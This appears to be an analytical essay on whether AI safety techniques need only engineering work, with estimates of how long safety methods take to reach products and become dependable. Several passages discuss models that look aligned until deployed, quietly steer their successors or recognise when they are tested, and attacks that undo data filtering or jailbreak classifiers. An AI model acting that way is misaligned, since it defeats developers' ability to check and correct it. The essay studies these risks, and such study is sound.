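Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar comparison with jet engines in a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*. He argued that nobody would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it and hope it was safe. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, and he expected AI to become safe the same way. TIME's editors added that thousands of passengers had died along the way. LeCun accepts that mistakes will hurt people, but in a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he wrote that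 getting AI safety slightly wrong "will not wipe out humanity".

LeCun used the comparison to object to OpenAI's schedule, arguing that nobody simply solves the safety of turbojets or cars, let alone in four years. He also told TIME that work on making superintelligent AI safe had not begun because nobody had a good design for such a system. So the engineering he had in mind includes inventing the system itself.

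Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a trial-and-error plan for aligning the first AI systems that match human experts. Developers would examine each model in many largely independent ways. If they found any sign of misalignment, they would look for the approximate cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. *Putting up Bumpers* argues that this could work without further breakthroughs, and expects a depth of understanding like that of today's machine learning rather than today's aerospace engineering.

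The essay acknowledges that repeated attempts can select for a model that gets past the checks. Suppose the checks pass every aligned model and 5% of misaligned ones. If one training attempt in five produces an aligned model, about 83% of the models that pass are aligned, but that share falls to about 17% if only one attempt in 100 does. A long run of failures is therefore a reason to distrust the model that finally passes.

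### When people can no longer check the work

All of these arguments rely on developers noticing when something has gone wrong. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned but thinks this is weak evidence about later ones. When a person can read a record of what a model did and see the fault, researchers can correct it and test again. If the model is smarter than the people checking it, they may have no reliable way to tell whether it did the right thing.

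Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, is most worried about training on long tasks, such as running a company. Such tasks reward a model for gathering money and influence. Enough training on them might produce a model with long-term goals of its own, which would have a reason to look aligned until it was in use. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and was still most concerned about it almost two years later. Developers had not yet done much training of this kind, so the good results to date were not a test of this possibility.

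In a reply to Garriga-Alonso, Hubinger agreed that a single new model probably could not take over the world. But developers will use each model to help build the next, and a misaligned model could quietly steer that work so that its successor shared its goals. Developers would not learn from that failure because they would not see it.

Even so, Hubinger's scepticism leaves a lot of room for engineering. The essay ranks difficulty on a scale from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks alignment could well be as hard as Apollo, which was an engineering project, but is more doubtful that it is as hard as P versus NP.

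Researchers still disagree about the danger. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Hubinger described current risks as low but saw a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years without proper safeguards. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported the next day that Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on RLHF, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, which would leave no chance to try again.

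### How safe is safe enough?

Whether known work will be enough also depends on the standard it has to meet. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, sets a very high standard in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He argues that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, an acceptable chance of human extinction is between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

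Those factors imply a present risk of about one in 1,000. The heads of AI companies have given much higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe, such as 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. Spread over ten years, that is about 1% a year, or one million to ten million times Russell's limit. All of these risk estimates are guesses, so the factor is also a guess.

Ordinary testing could never show that a system met Russell's standard. By the rule of three, showing that a yearly risk is below one in 100 million takes 300 million years of operation without a disaster. A developer would have to combine safeguards and argue that they fail independently. If four independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, all four fail together once in 100 million. But if a single weakness defeats all four once in 10,000 times, they fail together at least that often. A model's ability to recognise when it is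 being tested might be such a weakness.

Barak also favours many layers of defence and expects no single brilliant idea to solve AI safety. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make a model follow its rules with whatever reliability a user needs. His claim is therefore much weaker than saying that no new ideas are needed. If AI safety improved only as fast as aviation safety did, a millionfold improvement would take 150 years.

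Russell believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each kind of consequence. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, agrees that effort matters a great deal, and according to Transformer, he has written that international coordination and serious investment could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. A 7% risk would be a complete failure by Russell's standards, though a great achievement by some estimates.

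### Work that also moves the target

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that more work on practical methods is always progress. In *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers came to accept almost any project with a plausible story about how it would help, and that many such projects mainly made AI more capable.

One example is WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Some researchers at OpenAI regarded it as alignment work because a model that could look things up might be more honest. It became a direct forerunner of ChatGPT, and one team member described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo also finds little in the early RLHF papers on language models that a researcher interested only in capabilities would have done differently. Christiano disagrees about the consequences, and thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI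 had trained it only to imitate good conversations.

Ngo's account of people's motives is hard to check, and he does not claim to be confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. But the history of RLHF supports part of his case, since the method improved products long before anyone could show that it was dependable. Work that makes models both safer and more powerful may also raise the standard of safety they need. In a more recent assessment, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak says that alignment has improved as models have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

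### What closed each gap

The nine techniques give a more concrete test. In the table, "more labour" means more data, computing, testing or adjustment of a known method, and "a limit" means something that no amount of work can remove. The most plausible alternative is beside each verdict.

| Technique | What closed the gap to production | Alternative | What dependable use still needs | Alternative |
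|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | more labour | a new method | a new method | more labour |
| Adversarial training | no clear date | none | a new method | blocked by a limit |
| Misuse classifiers | more labour | none | more labour | a company's decision |
| Activation probes | a new method | more labour | a new method | more labour |
| Sparse autoencoders | not in production | none | a new method | blocked by a limit |
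| Text watermarks | a decision | a new method | blocked by a limit | a company's decision |
| Constitutional AI | more labour | none | more labour | a new method |
| Instruction hierarchy | more labour | none | more labour | blocked by a limit |
| Deliberative alignment | no gap after the paper | none | more labour | a new method |

Of the six techniques whose gap has been closed, four needed mainly labour, one needed a new method and one needed a decision. This is fair support for the claim that techniques get into products through work people already know how to do, but it is weaker than it looks, because Constitutional AI and the instruction hierarchy were chosen for the sample for their speed. Without those two, labour was the main need in two of the remaining four.

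Labour closed between three and five of the six gaps, depending on the verdicts for RLHF and Google's probes. RLHF needed better labels and a wider range of tasks, but it also needed the KL penalty, which someone could call a new method. Google's probes needed a new design for long prompts, but one could say that the new design only saved the cost of training the old one on such prompts. The watermark verdict fits OpenAI better than Google, which developed a new method and released it without a legal deadline.

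The verdicts on dependable use are much less certain, because they concern work that nobody has finished. Four techniques seem to need new methods, four seem to need more labour, and watermarks face a limit with short or predictable text. Depending on how the disputed cases are decided, the number of techniques that need more labour rather than new methods could be anywhere from zero to six of the nine.

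Substantial disagreements lie behind that range. More work keeps improving the instruction hierarchy, but prompt injection may never be fully solved. More worked examples have improved how models apply written principles, but researchers may need a new method to tell whether a model holds to its principles or just produces what its grader rewards. The limit on watermarks matters less for long, unedited passages, where a company could do much to show dependable use by choosing to measure and publish its error rates on real traffic.

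### Does "engineering" rule anything out?

A defender of the claim could reply that engineers have always had to make discoveries. Making turbojets safe, for example, took thermodynamics as well as patient work. On this view, inventing a better probe is as much engineering as labelling more examples for the old one. Labour and new methods together account for five of the six closed gaps and eight of the nine verdicts on dependable use.

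The reply is right about how engineers work, but it makes the claim nearly empty. If inventing new methods counts as engineering, "only engineering remains" could be true even if the work still needs decades of research and several inventions that nobody can yet describe. The claim would rule out only hard limits and the need for political or commercial decisions.

Ngo and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, ran into this problem in an online exchange. Ngo distinguished scientific work on alignment from engineering work. Scientific work, in his sense, might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it succeeded, people would know in advance. He wanted more of it, and thought relying on engineering meant relying on luck.

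Shah answered that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from engineering in this sense. He also pointed out that Ngo's definition counts a lot of what most people call science, including much academic research, as engineering. Ngo accepted that he needed to be careful with the terms.

Shah and Ngo still disagree even with the terms clarified. Shah expects practical work on alignment to reduce the risk substantially overall, while Ngo will not count on it. But Shah had acknowledged that his team's methods might prevent a catastrophe without anyone being able to know beforehand that they would. Whether the work is engineering is a less useful question than whether people can tell, before they depend on a method, that it will work.

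### What the claim would have to predict

Someone who thinks no new ideas are needed should list the methods they expect to be enough. They would be wrong if success later depended on a method not on the list. Without such a list, any invention looks like a known method once people are used to it.

Claiming that enough work of a known kind will succeed requires an error rate, a target and an estimate of how much each further unit of effort will help. Adversarial training shows how such a forecast can fail. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack would have reached about 84% by July 2026 if it had kept rising at its 2017–2024 rate, but it stayed at about 75%. The forecast would also need to include the amount of effort assumed, since accuracy could have stopped rising because the method had stalled or because researchers had moved on to other problems.

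A schedule needs a date, the resources it depends on and a way to recognise success. OpenAI's 2023 announcement included all three, which made it better than most. Its weak point was the promise of computing power. The team could not hold the company to that promise because nobody had agreed how to calculate the amount.

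## How can one estimate the wait for a technique demonstrated today?

The natural starting point for estimating when a new safety technique will be dependable is how long comparable techniques took. Other fields have recorded these times for decades, and AI safety now has nine cases.

### Lags in other fields

In a much-cited 1985 study, Samuel Redwine and William Riddle traced the spread of software technologies such as Unix and structured programming. Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, reports that they divided each history into six phases, from basic research to popularisation. A technology took 17 years on average, with a range of 11 to 23, to go from a formulated concept to being ready to spread widely. The last stretch, from a developed technology to wide availability, averaged 7.5 years.

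Pfleeger criticised Redwine and Riddle for defining "technology" loosely, since their cases included an Air Force regulation. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, lists 14 of the cases. Only six had reached the final phase by 1985, so only a minimum time is known for the other eight. Pfleeger and Locklear also disagree about whether the 23 years began with basic research or with the formulation of a concept. Redwine and Riddle thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timetable from those of others.

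Medicine's figure of 17 years is no more certain. Morris and colleagues explain that one of the three estimates behind it is the sum of lags that separate studies found for different phases. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and accounting for that range makes the total 17 to 23 years.

A crisis can also greatly shorten the wait. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Britain authorised a COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, although research on that type of vaccine had begun decades earlier.

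Differential privacy is closer to AI safety. It adds random noise to published statistics so that including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. The US Census Bureau used a variant in 2008 for a public map of where people live and work. It then applied the method to the 2020 census and published the first detailed counts in August 2021. The wait was about two years for a first product and 15 for a national census. The method came with a mathematical proof, but the bureau still had to choose ε, and many users complained that the noise distorted figures for small places. This is a single case, and people remember it because it succeeded.

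One published calculation, made with the help of AI models, estimates the labour that went into steam-engine safety instead of the time it took. It puts that work at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between about 1700 and 1900, and work on AI safety so far at 3,600 to 27,000. These figures are very rough. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 person-years of the steam total, but the calculation also assumes at least 500 inspectors over 45 years, which comes to at least 22,500. Labour is also hard to convert into a date, because a field can hire more people.

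### How AI differs

AI developers can move much faster than these fields in some ways. They can update a model for millions of users in days, and usually no regulator has to approve a new safeguard. A handful of companies serve most users, so a technique can reach many people without the slow persuasion that Redwine and Riddle studied.

Other differences make dependable use harder to reach for AI safety techniques than for boiler safety valves or medical treatments. AI systems may look for ways around their safeguards, and their designs change every few months. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes how Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam vehicle in 1769, 71 years after the first patent on a commercial steam pump. It had no brakes, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. Later engineers could learn from his mistake, but the essay argues that people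 who make a comparable one with a superintelligent system may not get another attempt.

Lags in other fields are therefore a poor guide to the lag in AI, but they show that a wait of 10 or 20 years between a good idea and general reliance on it is not unusual.

### Using the cases that have not arrived

In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to estimate waiting times that makes use of censored cases. Each time a technique arrives, the analyst works out what share of those still waiting did not arrive, and multiplies these shares together:

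*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*) over all arrival times *tᵢ* up to *t*.

*S*(*t*) is the estimated share of techniques still waiting at time *t*, *dᵢ* is the number that arrive at time *tᵢ*, and *nᵢ* is the number still waiting just before *tᵢ*. A censored case counts towards *nᵢ* only until its record ends.

The calculation below covers eight of the nine techniques. It leaves out adversarial training, which has no clear date for first production use. It uses the strict date for RLHF, Gemini's date for watermarks, and a lag of zero for deliberative alignment, because OpenAI released it before publishing the paper.

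| Months since demonstration | What happened | Waiting just before | Share still waiting after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Deliberative alignment arrived | 8 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 3 | Constitutional AI and the instruction hierarchy arrived | 7 | 87.5% × 5/7 = 62.5% |
| 4 | Misuse classifiers arrived | 5 | 62.5% × 4/5 = 50% |
| 21 | Text watermarks arrived | 4 | 50% × 3/4 = 37.5% |
| 38 | The record for sparse autoencoders ends | 3 | 37.5% |
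| 65 | RLHF arrived | 2 | 37.5% × 1/2 = 18.75% |
| 111 | Activation probes arrived | 1 | 0% |

Half of the techniques reached a product within four months, and 37.5% had still not reached one after two years. Leaving out sparse autoencoders because they have not reached a product would lower the second figure to two in seven, or 29%. The curve reaches zero only because the technique with the longest record happened to reach a product, so it does not mean that every technique will do so within 111 months.

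### How much one date matters

Several of these dates are open to dispute. Watermarks could count as in use from OpenAI's release, 44 months after the green-list paper, instead of from Gemini's. The lag for probes could be measured from the 2025 experiments on detecting misuse, which would make it about 12 months. The choice of techniques matters even more, since three of the eight were chosen because they were fast.

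| Version | Still waiting after two years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| As calculated above | 37.5% | 4 to 21 months |
| OpenAI's watermark instead of Gemini's | 50% | 4 to 44 months |
| Probes counted from 2025 | 25% | 4 to 12 months |
| Without the three fast training methods | 60% | 5 years 5 months |

The first three medians are ranges because exactly half of the techniques were still waiting throughout each range. Removing the fast methods raises the median from months to more than five years, so the overall median reflects how the cases were chosen more than it reflects safety techniques in general.

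Even a random sample of eight would be weak evidence. If three of eight techniques are still not in dependable use two years after demonstration, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 9% to 76%. Some of the lags are also only upper limits.

The individual cases are more useful than the average. A planner should first decide whether a new technique is more like the training methods that reached products within months or more like OpenAI's watermark, which took years.

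### The same calculation for dependable use

None of the nine records ends in dependable use, so all are censored. The estimated share still waiting therefore stays at 100% for the full eleven and a half years of the longest record, and the median wait is unknown.

The nine techniques have gone a combined total of about 48 years without becoming dependable. If we also assume that each had the same constant chance of becoming dependable in any year, the rule of three would put that chance below 3/48, or about 6%, with 95% confidence. The median wait would then be at least 11 years.

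But a constant chance of becoming dependable is implausible, since a new technique can hardly show stable error rates over several models in its first year. Without that assumption, we can conclude much less from the record. Only RLHF, adversarial training and probes have gone nine and a half years or more without becoming dependable. Even if 63% of all techniques became dependable within that time, there would be about a 5% chance that none of three techniques chosen at random did.

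Some of these waits could also end immediately if a company published several years of error rates showing that its technique had been dependable for a while.

### A recent case: removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts by deleting the relevant documents before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

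Their filter first checked each document against a list of biology terms linked to possible weapons. About 92% of the documents had too few of these terms to need a further check. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. This took less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, more than 8% of the total.

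The team tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, against 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the answers. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss on subjects outside biology.

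The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. O'Brien wrote on the forum LessWrong that the models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

### The obstacles to relying on a filter

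Ten thousand steps is many more than earlier safeguards withstood, but running that many costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing for one such attack at about $50. They also tested models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. After they removed viral proteins from the training data, further training on those proteins restored the lost ability for at most about $80, even in the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that good data would be harder to get than computing. The documents O'Brien's group used for the attack came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection might be even harder to assemble.

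An attacker can also supply the missing facts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models the summary of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it well. Adding Circuit Breakers stopped this, but it is one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

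*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) also found distribution shift when it compared several classifiers at Anthropic. The classifier that scored best on documents written by a language model did not help on real training data. Models trained with it as a second check answered slightly more of the dangerous questions correctly than models trained with no filter. The filter the team chose lowered the score on those questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the measured knowledge.

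Multiple-choice questions also measure the ability to cause harm only indirectly. A reader replying to O'Brien objected that a capable model might work out the missing facts from general chemistry and physics, and that a developer could prevent this only by crippling the model. Tests on a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't settle this, because a model that size is far weaker than the systems that cause the most concern.

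On the other hand, two studies suggest that filtering has more effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous text, deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Maiwald and colleagues also found larger effects in larger models, and retraining those models cost more.

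Filtering also removes facts that help people make vaccines. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer that wants one version with virology for trusted laboratories and another without it has to train two models. The post describes storing such knowledge in removable parts of a single model instead, but Anthropic has not used this method in any production model and is not sure it ever will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow kinds of behaviour.

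### Who filters now

Filtering was in products before *Deep Ignorance* (2025) was published. OpenAI disclosed that for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, it reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the lag from *Deep Ignorance* to first production use is about minus 15 months. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI also cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half.

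Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic filtering, but the term can mean very different things. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves filters for individual harms for later. In the disclosures that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed, no developer gave precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how well the filter worked. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the study, told Fortune (2025) that the companies "are incredibly secretive", partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright.

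### When filtering might become dependable

Filtering is easier to assess than most safeguards because it works on training documents. A developer can measure the share of dangerous documents the filter misses, and how much dangerous knowledge the finished model retains, without reading anyone's private conversations. Filtering also costs little, and a company can reuse a filter for its next model, as OpenAI did.

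For models that stay on the developer's own computers, the wait could plausibly be three to ten years from the August 2025 paper, ending between 2028 and 2035. The early date requires a developer to build a good test from real documents in 2027 and publish stable results for several new models in 2028. The late date is a judgement based on the oldest techniques, which have waited nine and a half years or more. It could easily be wrong, because no technique has yet reached dependable use. Even a dependable version would only reduce what a model knows, so the developer would still need classifiers to deal with facts that users or search tools supply.

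For open-weight models, filtering alone will probably never protect dependably against a capable attacker, who can cheaply retrain the model or give it the text that was filtered out. Filtering combined with some new method might, but there is no good basis for estimating the latest date by which that would happen.

The team's statements show why the two cases differ. In the 2025 paper, O'Brien and colleagues called improving the filter's accuracy "a tractable engineering problem". O'Brien later wrote that the wider problem of stopping open-weight models from learning dangerous facts, or from reasoning about them when supplied, seemed "bottlenecked on science rather than scaling known techniques".

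### Can AI-run research shorten the wait?

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude writes a large majority of the code in Anthropic's products, and the company says this has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Faster programming shortens only part of the wait, because developers also have to test a safety technique. As AI speeds up the earlier stages, testing becomes the bottleneck.

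Suppose a technique needs four months of design and programming and eight months of trials on real users. If AI makes the design and programming ten times faster, the total falls from 12 months to 8.4, a saving of 30%. Even if that work took no time, the total would still be eight months because of the trials.

AI can speed up testing too. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its models, Anthropic's automated investigators look for planted flaws, and Google has automated the design of probes. These systems help most when a program can score the result quickly, and less when the evidence must come from months of real use or when people disagree about what counts as success.

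Attackers can also automate their work. Cunningham and colleagues noted that outside experts used automated tools to find a universal jailbreak for one of Anthropic's classifier designs. Testing against such attackers could use up some of the time that AI saves.

### Comparison with forecasts of AI progress

Whether these waits are too long depends on how soon AI matches the best human researchers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

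If Patel is right, a technique demonstrated today has about two years. Depending on whether the three fast methods count, 40% to 62.5% of the techniques in the calculation reached a product within that time. Seven of the nine have a record of at least two years, and none of those seven was shown to be dependable within two years. Erdil's date would leave about 13 years, longer than any wait recorded so far. That would allow time to try several generations of methods and discard the ones that fail, although the record can't show that 13 years is enough.

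If the near forecasts are right, techniques that nobody has demonstrated yet would have the least time for testing. One that first works in 2028 might reach products within months, but people would have almost no record of its errors by the time AI matched the best researchers. They would have to rely on AI systems for much of the testing, and would need some way to check those systems with the techniques available by then. On that timetable, measuring existing techniques is more urgent than it would be if AI didn't match the best researchers until 2040.
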